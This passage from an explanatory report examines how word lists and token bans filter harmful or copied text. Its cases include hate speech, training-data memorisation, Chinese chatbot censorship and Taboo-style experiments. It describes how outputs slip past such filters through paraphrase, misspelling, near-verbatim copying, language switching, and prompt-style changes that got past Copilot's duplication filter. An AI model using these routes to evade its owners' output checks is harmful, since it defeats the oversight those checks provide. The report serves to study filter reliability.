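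The 9% is not SiftNinja's coverage of real posts, because people don't write the different kinds of hate in the proportions that the researchers chose. If $w_k$ is the share of violations of kind $k$, and $c_k$ is the coverage of that kind, the overall coverage is

$$c = \sum_k w_k c_k.$$

SiftNinja flagged 50% of the cases in the slur test and about 7% of all the other hateful cases. At those rates, it would catch around 41% of the hateful posts on a site where 80% of them contained slurs, and around 11% on a site where 10% did. The same filter could therefore look fairly useful or nearly useless, depending on how common slurs are in a site's hateful posts.

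### Ordinary words with a second meaning

Some hateful messages contain a word that the owner of a word list could add, but most people use that word innocently. A dog whistle is an expression that has an ordinary meaning for most readers and another, often hateful, meaning for a particular group. For example, "cosmopolitan" means "worldly" to most people, but some antisemites use it to mean "Jewish".

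Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles with over 1,000 variant forms. They then filled 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with the ordinary name of a group, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective, a trained classifier, gave the sentences with dog whistles lower toxicity scores on average than the others, so dog whistles are a problem for more than word lists. The test is somewhat artificial because the rest of each sentence was openly hateful, while in real speech it often seems as harmless as the dog whistle.

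Adding the glossary to a word list would catch many more dog whistles, but it would also flag a lot of harmless text. The glossary includes "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", and Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most of its terms have harmless meanings that may be more common than the hateful ones. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which usually refers to the bean but can also be an insult implying that liberals are weak and effeminate. The paper uses language models to separate the coded uses of such words from the ordinary ones. A word list can't do this because the word is spelled the same way in both cases.

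The terms are also hard to find in the first place. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles, it produced 45% of those in their glossary. It produced 69% of the terms common in political speech, but only 13% of those that began on the internet. Newer models would probably produce more of them, but the terms keep changing. In 1988 a television advertisement supporting George Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. His name worked as a dog whistle, but it soon stopped working after people publicly called the advertisement racist.

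Dog whistles also make it harder to decide what counts as a violation, because speakers choose them so that most reasonable readers won't hold them responsible for the coded meaning. A reference judge who doesn't know the code will mark the message as harmless. The measurement will then underestimate how much abuse the list misses, because the judge has missed the same messages.

### How people changed their tags on Instagram

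People also change their wording in response to a list. After Instagram restricted some of the tags used to share posts promoting eating disorders, users began to spell the tags differently. One variant of "thigh gap", "#thyghgapp", appears in the title of a study of these communities by Stevie Chancellor's team. According to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the study, posts with the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community.

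The university's full headline adds that banning words "makes it worse", but the comparison doesn't establish this. People with the most severe problems may have been the most determined to keep posting, and so the most likely to adopt new spellings. Chancellor suggested keeping the tags searchable and showing links to sources of help.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings in this community became more frequent over time. Avoiding a ban may not be the only reason, since the researchers note that distinctive writing also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders.

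These tags are disguised spellings, not paraphrases, because the reader is meant to recognise the original word. Lowercasing the text and removing punctuation don't undo a changed letter, but a program can compare words by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Anarexia" is one edit from "anorexia", and "thyghgapp" is two from "thighgap", so a list that allowed two edits would catch both. If the shop allowed two edits for "refund", its list would also catch "defund", "refined" and "rebound".

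Edit distance doesn't help when people replace a listed word with a code name. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, a review of research on such posts, describes ambiguous tags that conceal their connection with self-harm. One group of researchers confirmed what the tags meant by checking whether people used them in the same way on several platforms. Moderators can list a tag once they know it, but according to the review, these tags change constantly and soon go out of date.

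Misspellings can account for a large share of what even a good filter misses. When Yang and colleagues examined 100 toxic chat lines that ToxBuster had missed, they found that 65 were missed because of misspellings and another 25 contained implicit racism, sexism or ageism. Some of the misspellings may have been accidents. ToxBuster is also a trained model, and a word list would miss many more correctly spelled insults. Still, an estimate of how often paraphrases get past a list will be too high if it uses human posts without normalising their spelling first.

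### What lists flag by mistake

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues measured false alarms by looking only at tweets that contained a term from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three people read each tweet in a random sample. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets, and only 5% of these were labeled hate speech, so the list flagged about 19 other tweets for every hateful one.

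Whether a match is a false alarm depends on what the list's owner wants to stop. A further 76% of the tweets were offensive but not hateful, so the list would have been right about 81% of the time for an owner who wanted to stop both kinds. Many of the offensive tweets contained sexist insults, which the readers tended not to consider hateful. Another 17% of the tweets were neither hateful nor offensive. The list included words such as "bird" and "charlie", which people seldom use as insults.

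Davidson and colleagues recommend a smaller, more precise list for anyone who has to use one. This would reduce false alarms but could increase misses. Their study can't show by how much, because every tweet in it contained a listed term.

In the test of CleanSpeak, about a third of the lines it flagged in Rainbow Six Siege and For Honor were harmless, as were three quarters of the news comments it flagged. Of every 1,000 news comments, about 80 were toxic. CleanSpeak caught 54 of these but also flagged about 160 harmless comments. Perspective, a trained classifier, caught 49 and flagged only about 10 harmless ones. On the news comments, the classifier therefore raised far fewer false alarms than the word list but missed slightly more toxic comments.

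Longer texts are more likely to contain a listed word by chance. If each word independently matches the list with probability $p$, a text of $n$ words contains a match with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If one harmless word in 1,000 matches, the chance of a false alarm is 0.3% for a three-word chat line, 5% for a 55-word comment, and 63% for a 1,000-word page. Listed words tend to occur together, so the real increase is less steep, but the same list is likely to raise more false alarms on a chatbot's long answers than on its short ones.

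The same effect appears in C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers removed every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the collection with and without this step and found that it removed 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the text. On average, a removed page was more than three times as long as one that stayed.

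Dodge and colleagues found that the list also disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. Some words that are slurs when outsiders use them are ordinary or affectionate within the group, and a program that checks only for the word treats both uses alike. In HateCheck, SiftNinja wrongly flagged 66 of 81 harmless sentences containing such reclaimed slurs.

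Trained classifiers can make the same mistake. Perspective flagged 58 of the 81. It also flagged nearly all of the sentences that rejected hate, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", while SiftNinja, the list-like system, passed nearly all of them. SiftNinja had fewer false alarms overall, but mainly because it flagged so little. The results don't transfer directly to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten more languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

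### From people to chatbots

People change their wording because a platform deletes their posts, hides their tags or bans them, and sometimes because an unusual spelling marks them as members of a group. A language model can produce wording that isn't on the list without any such motive, because it draws its words according to their probabilities. It can write "Your money will be back by Friday" in one conversation and "You will receive a full refund" in the next, even if its training and instructions never mentioned the list.

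Normalising the spelling will probably help less with a chatbot's writing than with people's, because a chatbot has little reason to write "r.e.f.u.n.d" unless a user asks for it. The kinds of violation are also likely to differ. A chatbot that usually writes politely will probably use few slurs even when it says something insulting, and lists catch slurs better than other kinds of human abuse.

People who learn which words a platform blocks can switch to new ones, so the list's coverage can fall from month to month. A chatbot is easier to guard in this respect, because a model that doesn't learn from its blocked answers won't adapt to the list. If the chatbot's owner measures the list's coverage on a representative sample of answers, the result should remain roughly valid until the owner changes the model or its instructions, or customers start to ask for different things.

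## Do models get past a word list when nobody asks them to?

Models can get past a word list without being asked to, even if they have no information about the list, as long as they give some probability to violations it does not cover. How many of those violations reach a reader depends partly on what the program does after a match.

### Blocking, retrying and banning tokens

Suppose the customer in the earlier example asks about a late parcel, but the model now promises a refund in listed words 70% of the time, promises one in unlisted words 20% of the time, and gives a harmless reply the other 10%. Without a list, 90% of customers would get a promise. The list's coverage is 70/90, or 78%.

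If the program blocks every flagged answer, 70% of customers see a standard message and 20% get an unlisted promise. If it instead retries until an answer passes the list, every customer gets an answer, and 0.20/0.30, or 67%, of them get an unlisted promise. Retrying lets through more than three times as many promises, even though the coverage is the same.

A limit on retries gives a result in between. If a share $a$ of the drafts are listed promises and a share $b$ are unlisted ones, a program that gives up after $k$ drafts releases a promise in this share of cases:

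$$b\,\frac{1-a^k}{1-a}$$

In the example, that is 20% with one draft, 34% with two and 44% with three.

Better coverage helps less than one might expect when the program keeps retrying. Suppose the owner finds most of the missing phrases, so that 85% of drafts are listed promises, 5% are unlisted promises and 10% are harmless. Coverage rises to 94%, and blocking now releases a promise in only 5% of cases. Retrying still releases a promise in 33% of cases (5/15), because only 10% of the model's drafts are harmless.

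The program could also ban the token "refund" while the model is writing. This can give a very different result from retrying, though it is faster because the model avoids the word on its first attempt. The table shows two imaginary models with the same 70/20/10 split.

| Share of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "You will get a full refund" (listed promise) | 70% | 70% |
| "You will get a full repayment" (unlisted promise) | 5% | 0% |
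| "You will get a full explanation" (harmless) | 0% | 5% |
| Other unlisted promises | 15% | 20% |
| Other harmless replies | 10% | 5% |
| **Promises after retrying** | 67% | 67% |
| **Promises after banning "refund"** | 90% | 20% |

The ban has no effect until the model has written "You will get a full", which both models do 75% of the time. Model A then has only "repayment" left, so it makes as many promises as it would without the ban. Model B has only "explanation" left, so the ban works as well as blocking, without showing any customer a standard message.

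Retrying makes every permitted text about 3.3 times as likely here, but a ban multiplies different texts by different numbers. If $\alpha_t$ is the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$, the ban multiplies the probability of a text by

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n},$$

a result that *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives for programs that force a model's output into a fixed format. For "You will get a full repayment", the last factor is 5/75, so the ban makes this sentence 15 times as likely. It leaves the probabilities of the other permitted answers as they were. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains what it would take to match the result of retrying: the program would have to weight each possible next token by the chance that the model goes on to finish an acceptable text. A simple ban doesn't look ahead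 in this way.

Developers accept the distortion because retrying can be slow. A program that retries needs $1/(1-h)$ drafts on average, where $h$ is the share of drafts that match the list. That is 3.3 drafts in the example, but 100 if 99% of drafts match. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) gives this slowness as the reason developers moved to methods that rule out tokens during writing.

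Nobody has told the model about the list in any of these cases. In experiments modelled on the word game Taboo, researchers tell a model which words to avoid. That instruction puts the model under pressure, so these experiments belong with the evidence on pressure.

### Banning swear words in GPT-2 and Llama-2

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested a token ban on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, gave the model the first half of each, and had it write 25 continuations of each half, up to 20 tokens long. They also had it write with no opening text. The ban used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which was also used to remove web pages from C4. Because GPT-2 often builds a word from several tokens, the program let the model begin a banned word but set the probability of the token that would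 complete the word to zero.

Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5 on Perspective, and measured how often at least one of the 25 texts was toxic. The ban lowered this figure from 0.33 to 0.27 with no opening text, from 0.48 to 0.43 after harmless openings, and from 0.88 to 0.81 after toxic ones. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents lowered the three figures much more, to 0.09, 0.23 and 0.59.

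If each text is independently toxic with probability $p$, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is $1-(1-p)^{25}$. With no opening text, the fall from 0.33 to 0.27 therefore means that $p$ fell from about 1.6% to about 1.25%, so the ban removed roughly a fifth of the toxic texts. The same conversion doesn't work for the fall from 0.88 to 0.81, because some openings lead to toxic text far more often than others. An opening that produces toxic text half the time will almost certainly do so at least once in 25 attempts, even if a ban halves that rate. The number of toxic texts may therefore have fallen by more than those two figures suggest.

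These figures also don't measure the list's coverage. That would require running the list over GPT-2's ordinary output and counting how many of the toxic texts contained a listed word. The toxic texts that remained after the ban include some that would never have contained a listed word and others in which GPT-2 replaced one. Coverage can be much higher than the reduction a ban achieves. The list covers 78% of Model A's promises, but the ban doesn't reduce them at all.

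Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, found a much larger effect with Llama-2, a model from 2023. It has 7 billion parameters, while the GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues used has 124 million. Ko and colleagues added a ban on 403 words from the same public list to their own method, SASA, which uses labelled comments to find a boundary between toxic and harmless text in the model's internal representations. At each step, SASA raises the scores of tokens that move the text away from the toxic side. They tested only with openings from the "challenging" part of Gehman's collection, all of which had reliably led earlier models to write toxic text.

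| Model and openings | Chance of a toxic text in 25, without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no opening | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2, harmless openings | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2, toxic openings | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 with weakest SASA, challenging openings | 0.942 | 0.495 |
| Llama-2 with strongest SASA, challenging openings | 0.447 | 0.080 |

SASA probably explains part of the difference, because it removed other kinds of toxic text more thoroughly than swearing. Perspective also scores threats, insults and profanity separately. Between plain Llama-2 and the strongest setting of SASA, the figure for threats fell 92%, from 0.308 to 0.024, while the figure for profanity fell only 59%, from 0.929 to 0.380. Much of the remaining toxic text was therefore swearing, which a list of swear words is well suited to stop. Ko and colleagues suggest word filtering for outputs that are toxic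 because of a single curse word.

At the weakest setting, however, SASA had hardly changed the output, and the ban still cut the figure almost in half. The choice of openings may be the reason. Many of the challenging openings contain swear words, and Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 swore somewhat more after such openings. The two programs may also have applied the ban differently. Ko and colleagues say theirs set the probability of the banned words to zero. If it did so for every token that forms part of a banned word, it would also have blocked many harmless words, making the output both less toxic and less natural. Perspective also changes over time, as Ko and colleagues point out, so its scores from 2020 and 2024 may not be comparable. Ko and colleagues did not test the ban without SASA, which would have shown more directly what the ban does to Llama-2.

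The ban made Llama-2's text less fluent. Ko and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when another model, here a Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, finds the text less predictable. If that model gives the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right).$$

At the weakest setting of SASA, the ban raised perplexity from 5.72 to 14.15, and at the strongest from 7.20 to 19.66.

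A ban tends to have this effect when the banned words held most of the probability. *(G)I-DLE* (2025) notes that scaling up the remaining probabilities then exaggerates small differences between tokens that were very unlikely before the ban. The model also has to continue from a phrase it would seldom have written. Some of the rise in perplexity may not mean worse writing, though. After an opening full of swear words, the larger model gives another swear word a high probability, so even a readable polite word raises the perplexity.

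A single surprising word would not account for all of the rise. In a text of 20 tokens, replacing a token of probability 1/2 with one of probability 1/1,000 multiplies the perplexity by $500^{1/20}$, or about 1.4, which would raise 5.72 only to about 7.8. The ban must have changed several words in many of the texts, led to odd continuations, or garbled a few texts badly enough to raise the average. Gehman and colleagues report perplexities for several of their methods but not for the word filter, so there is no GPT-2 figure for comparison.

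Neither study can show how much of the remaining toxic text was paraphrase. A text that Perspective still rates as toxic may contain a paraphrased insult or a swear word that the list lacks. Gehman and colleagues also acknowledge that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swear words and slurs, so Perspective's errors make the ban look more effective than it is. If a ban turns a crude insult into a polite but equally hostile one, the score can fall below 0.5. Their own ratings of 100 GPT-2 texts had a correlation of 0.65 with Perspective's, compared with 0.83 for text written by people.

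Both models are also old. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests or be polite, and neither was the version of Llama-2 that Ko and colleagues used. A chatbot of 2026 swears much less in ordinary use, so the percentages in the table are poor estimates for it.

### Copies with a word or two changed

Some lists are meant to stop a model from repeating its training data, which may be private or under copyright. Copying is easier to measure than promises or insults, because a program can compare the output with the original.

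Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built what amounts to an enormous word list. It contained every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Their method, MemFree decoding, checks each token before the model writes it. If the token would complete a sequence on the list, the program sets its probability to zero and the model uses another.

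A Bloom filter makes such a large list practical. This is a long row of bits, all of which start at zero. To store a sequence, the program applies several hash functions to it, each of which turns the sequence into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a sequence, it calculates the same positions again. If any of those bits is zero, the program never stored the sequence. If all of them are one, it probably did, though other sequences may have set the same bits by coincidence. For $N$ sequences and a false alarm rate $f$, the row needs

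$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At a rate of 1%, that is fewer than ten bits per sequence, however long the sequence is. Ippolito and colleagues' filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences.

They tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile. They gave the largest model, which has 6 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and had it write the next 50, always choosing the most likely token. Without the filter, the model completed more than 12,000 passages exactly. With the filter, it completed four, which were not on the list because they occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

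The list blocked nearly everything it was designed to block, but the model still wrote many near-copies. Changing one token breaks every ten-token sequence that contains it, so the model can then copy nine more tokens exactly before the next one completes a listed sequence. A passage can therefore match the original in nine tokens out of ten and contain nothing on the list. Avoiding the list this way takes about five changes in a 50-token text, and Ippolito and colleagues found that most of the model's texts had fewer than five changes.

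Some of the changes were synonyms. In a passage from a novel, the filter rejected "said" and then "replied", so the model wrote "answered". Elsewhere, "claim" became "claims" and a capital letter became lowercase. After "California Department of Fish and", the filter rejected "Wildlife" and "Game", and the model wrote "Wildife". A token ban can therefore produce disguised spellings that nobody asked for. Normalising the text would undo the change of case but would not restore the missing letter or replace "answered" with "said".

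The model's training had made the original passage very likely, and the ban removed one token at a time, so the next most likely token often allowed the passage to continue almost unchanged. This does not mean that the model was trying to escape the filter.

MemFree reduced copying overall. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Larger models copied more closely without the filter, but with it the average score stayed near 0.6 at all four model sizes they tested. They treated a score above 0.75 as a near-copy, but warned that this threshold can include texts that aren't near-copies and miss some that are. Many of the closest copies that remained were lists of numbers, which a reader might not mind.

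A shorter sequence length would catch more near-copies but also block more ordinary phrases. Even at ten tokens, the filter contained part of the name "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". The filter would have blocked at least one sequence in 89% of the human-written summaries in a collection covering American bills. Accidental matches alone could account for much of this. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a text with 200 ten-token sequences has an 87% chance of at least one accidental match.

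GitHub's commercial programming assistant, Copilot, had a similar filter. Users could choose to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, ignoring differences in spacing. Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot passages that occur often in the Pile, and some of its continuations passed the filter with small differences from the original. In the text of a software licence, for instance, it wrote "redistribut" for "redistribute" and "OR" for "or". They give examples but no rate, so the results don't show how often near-copies got through. GitHub has not published exactly how the filter works. If it only withholds exact copies, the errors need not be a response to it, because the filter would hide Copilot's accurate copies and show users the inaccurate ones.

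The researchers could also get past the filter by changing the style of the code in their prompts. Copilot continued in the new style, so its output no longer matched the stored text. They think an honest user might write some of these prompts, but a person makes this change rather than the model alone.

Later research shows how much an exact match can miss. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate the probability that a model continues a passage with either the exact original or a version that differs by a few tokens. There are too many such versions to check individually, so their method keeps only the most likely partial continuations at each step, about 20, and then adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower limit because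 it leaves out every near-copy that the search dropped.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters gave the original continuation a probability of 14.3%. Two near-copies had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the most likely continuation was a near-copy. A filter that blocked only the exact continuation would miss at least 60% of the copies. If the program retried after each match, the chance of an exact or near-copy would fall only from 35.8% to about 25%. For some other passages, the exact text had a probability of zero and the near-copies together had more than 85%, so the same filter would catch nothing. MemFree is stricter than this hypothetical filter because it checks every run of ten tokens, not just the whole continuation.

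Cooper and colleagues chose a passage that illustrates their point, and most text is not memorised at all. When they tested OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, 1.42% of the passages had at least a one in 1,000 chance of being copied exactly. Including near-copies raised the figure to 2.57%, so a test for exact copies would have missed nearly half of the passages at risk.

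Like small models such as GPT-Neo, larger commercial models can reproduce long texts almost word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave chatbots the beginning of a book and asked them to continue it exactly. In August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim. Most of the experiments with other books in copyright recovered 10% or less. Because the researchers asked for copies, the study does not show whether the models would copy unprompted. It also does not measure what a filter would have missed. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats near-verbatim copies as a copyright question even where nobody can extract the exact text.

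An experiment on training data offers an analogy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly, deleted every exact occurrence from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some remained in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Looser matching worked well here, but it suits training data better than a chatbot's answers, because a developer loses little by deleting some harmless text from a huge collection, while customers notice when a filter blocks good answers.

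### The same question asked five times

Filters on commercial chatbots can also give different results when a user repeats a question. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the chatbots Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, whose owners must enforce Chinese censorship rules. With three experts, they wrote 80 questions on sensitive subjects, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They sent all 240 queries to each chatbot five times in March 2025.

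The researchers decrypted the traffic between their browser and each service, which let them see when a block occurred. Some services refused a question before the model had written anything. In other cases the model began to answer, and then a filter replaced the text with an error message. Often most of the answer had already reached the user's computer.

When the question filters in DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao stopped a question once, they stopped it in all five runs. Filters on the answers were much less consistent. Of 349 queries with at least one blocked answer, only 29 had a blocked answer in all five runs. Kimi's answer filter, for example, withdrew 203 answers to 82 queries, an average of about two and a half out of five per query. Someone who tried each of those queries once would have seen only about half of them blocked.

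The difference makes sense, because the model gave a different answer each time it was asked the same question. Some questions almost force the model to use a sensitive term. "Who is the leader of China?" leads to the name Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek's filter blocked the answers in at least four of the five runs in every language. Most questions leave the model more choice of words, so a filter may block one answer and pass the next.

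The answers that passed were not necessarily paraphrases of the blocked ones. A model may have described the same event in other words, or left it out. The chatbots could also search the web, which changed what the answers were about. DeepSeek's filter blocked 74% of its answers when it completed a search and 12% when it skipped the search. The search results may have brought sensitive facts into the answers, or DeepSeek may have searched more often when the question was sensitive. In some runs, a service stopped the process after the search but before the model wrote anything, so the filter on answers had nothing to check.

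The study is also only an analogy for word lists, because Ablove and colleagues observed the services from outside and some of the filters on answers may be trained classifiers. The companies update their models and websites often, so the exact rates probably no longer hold. To find out how much of the variation comes from wording, a researcher would need to save all five answers to each question, have a person group them by what they claim, and check how often the filter treats answers in the same group differently.

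## What happens when a model is told the list or pressed to avoid it?

A deployed model may have information about the list that guards its output. The shop's owner could copy the six patterns into the chatbot's instructions and tell it to avoid them, hoping to prevent bad answers instead of having to block them. A customer could also ask the chatbot not to use a certain word.

After such an instruction, the owner can't judge the chatbot by counting matches. In the earlier example, the chatbot promises a refund in 12 of 1,000 answers, and the list catches six of those promises. Suppose the owner adds the instruction and the list stops matching anything. The chatbot may have stopped making the six promises that the list used to catch, which leaves six. Or it may still make all 12 in wording the list doesn't match, doubling the number that reach customers. Coverage falls from 50% to zero in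 both cases, because the list flags none of the promises that remain.

### Taboo as a test

In the party game Taboo, a player tries to get others to guess a word without saying it or any of the related words printed on a card. A model does much the same thing when it gets a forbidden promise past a word list by expressing it in other words.

*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) shows a game in which Llama 3.1 405B had to give a clue for "ugly" without using the taboo words "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". Its clue began "Something that is not pleasing to the eye". This means much the same as "displeasing", but a search for that word or the stem "displeas…" would not match it.

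In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in Italian, using 194 cards from a printed edition of the game. They tested two open-weight models, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and ran the second both with and without written reasoning before its answer. Each model had to describe the target in at most 30 words.

In one condition, the researchers didn't mention the forbidden words. In another, they listed the words and told the model to avoid them and anything with the same root. They also tried two kinds of ban applied while the model wrote, and a method that changes the model's internal activity. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the game's rules.

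| Condition | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Told the forbidden words | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Each word checked during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal activity changed | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

These figures also count a description as a failure if it contains the target word, which was not on the list of forbidden words. Without those failures, a list of each card's forbidden words and their related forms would have flagged 64% of Gemma's descriptions when the prompt had no rule and 7% when it included the one-sentence instruction. For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell from 70% to 25% without reasoning and from 63% to under 2% with reasoning.

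### What the bans blocked

For the advance ban, the program takes the stem of each forbidden word and, before the model writes anything, bans every token in its vocabulary that begins with the stem or matches the beginning of it. This blocks inflected forms, but can also block many harmless words.

One card has the target "accipicchia", an Italian exclamation of surprise, and forbids the phrase "per la miseria", another exclamation. The program split the phrase into words and treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems, so it banned 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and the beginning of unrelated words such as "larghezza" ("width"). On average, the program banned 469 of the 262,145 tokens in the vocabulary per card. If the shop's owner split the phrase "will get a refund" in the same way, the chatbot could not use "will", "get" or "a".

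The other ban applies after the model finishes a word, when the program compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If it matches one, the program goes back to the start of the word, blocks the token that began it, and has the model continue from there. This leaves far more of the vocabulary available, but takes longer when the program has to go back.

Under both bans, nearly all the remaining failures came from descriptions that gave away the target word. With no rule, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning did this in 12.9% of its descriptions. Each ban raised the figure to 17.5%, while the instruction lowered it to 3.1%. With reasoning, the figure rose from 4.1% to 7.7% under the advance ban and 12.4% under the other ban. Banning the listed words seems to have made the model somewhat more likely to use the target word itself, which neither ban covered.

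The last method doesn't ban words. Candussio and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each forbidden word, they found the feature that responded most strongly to it. They then changed the activity in one of Gemma's later layers at every step:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \mathbf{d}$$

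Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activity, $\mathbf{d}$ is the average direction of the features for the forbidden words, and $\alpha$ sets how hard the program pushes away from that direction. With the concept suppressed this way, Gemma still used a forbidden word exactly as printed in 31% of its descriptions, compared with 52% when it had no rule. Asking Gemma to avoid the words was much more effective.

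### Whether people understood the descriptions

A good description in Taboo avoids every forbidden word and still lets someone guess the target, so Candussio and colleagues showed some of the model's descriptions to eight people. They guessed correctly 23.4% of the time when the model had been told the forbidden words, 38.1% when a ban had stopped it from writing them, and 31.0% when the researchers had changed its internal activity.

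The researchers suggest that a ban pushes the model towards precise paraphrases, whereas an instruction makes it cautious and vague. If so, a shop that blocks "refund" while its chatbot writes could get clearer promises in unlisted words than a shop that asks the chatbot to avoid the word. Gemma and gpt-oss-20b also acted as guessers, and in five of six comparisons, clues written under each kind of ban were easier for them than clues written under the instruction.

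The human evidence for this is thin, however. The percentages come from 15 correct guesses out of 64 after the instruction and 24 out of 63 after a ban. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Some of the difference may also come from descriptions that gave away the target, which made up about 10% of all descriptions written under a ban and 2% of those written after the instruction. If the guessers saw them in the same proportions, they could account for about half of the difference.

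Many descriptions failed because they were wrong. Gemma described "semolino" ("semolina") as a small drop of liquid under one of the bans, and as a bump on the skin when the researchers changed its internal activity. gpt-oss-20b described woodworking when the target was "carpenter". A model that avoids the listed words but loses the meaning is no threat to the list's owner, though its answers may not be much use to customers.

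About 6% of the descriptions that people saw from the two bans drifted into English, French or Spanish, as did 45% of those from the internal method. This never happened after the instruction. Switching languages can get past any list written in only one language, and here nobody had asked for the switch.

People were far better at giving clues. When the eight participants wrote their own descriptions with time to think, others guessed the word 85% of the time. They guessed it 95% of the time from spoken descriptions, but speakers could adjust those as they went along, so the written ones are a fairer comparison with the models. All but one of the 40 written descriptions followed the rules. So people can avoid the listed words and still make themselves understood, which these two models usually couldn't do.

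Models with low scores may still have no trouble wording a promise. A Taboo player starts with no idea what the target is, while a customer who has asked about a refund already knows the subject, so "Yes, by Friday" is a clear promise in the shop even though it would be a useless clue in Taboo. But Taboo explicitly asks the model to get a meaning across. A chatbot told to avoid the word "refund" has no such task, and may respond by promising fewer refunds. Taboo scores therefore measure whether a model can convey a meaning without the banned words, and are little evidence of how often it would do so in a shop.

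### Stronger models

Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-20b are small, and there is less evidence about how well larger models convey a meaning under these rules. Candussio and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe ten of the cards, but only the two small models guessed. Gemma's ten most likely answers included the target for 25% of Claude's descriptions, 30% of Gemini's and 30% of those written by people. Its first choice was never right for the descriptions written by people, so Gemma is too weak a guesser for these similar scores to show that Claude and Gemini give clues as well as people do.

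Other models show the same weakness when they guess. In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested models on Concept, a board game in which players guess a word from a series of hints. People succeed more than 90% of the time, but no model exceeded 40%. An experiment that uses a model to judge whether a clue works could therefore miss a lot of meaning that a human would pick up.

Schlangen and colleagues had one model play both roles in Taboo, with a program passing clues and guesses between the two. People scored 80.5 out of 100 at Taboo. The best model on the researchers' leaderboard at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 82.2 over four games including Taboo, while people averaged 86.9. This suggests a strong model could already come close to human play in 2025, but the average doesn't show how well it did at Taboo itself.

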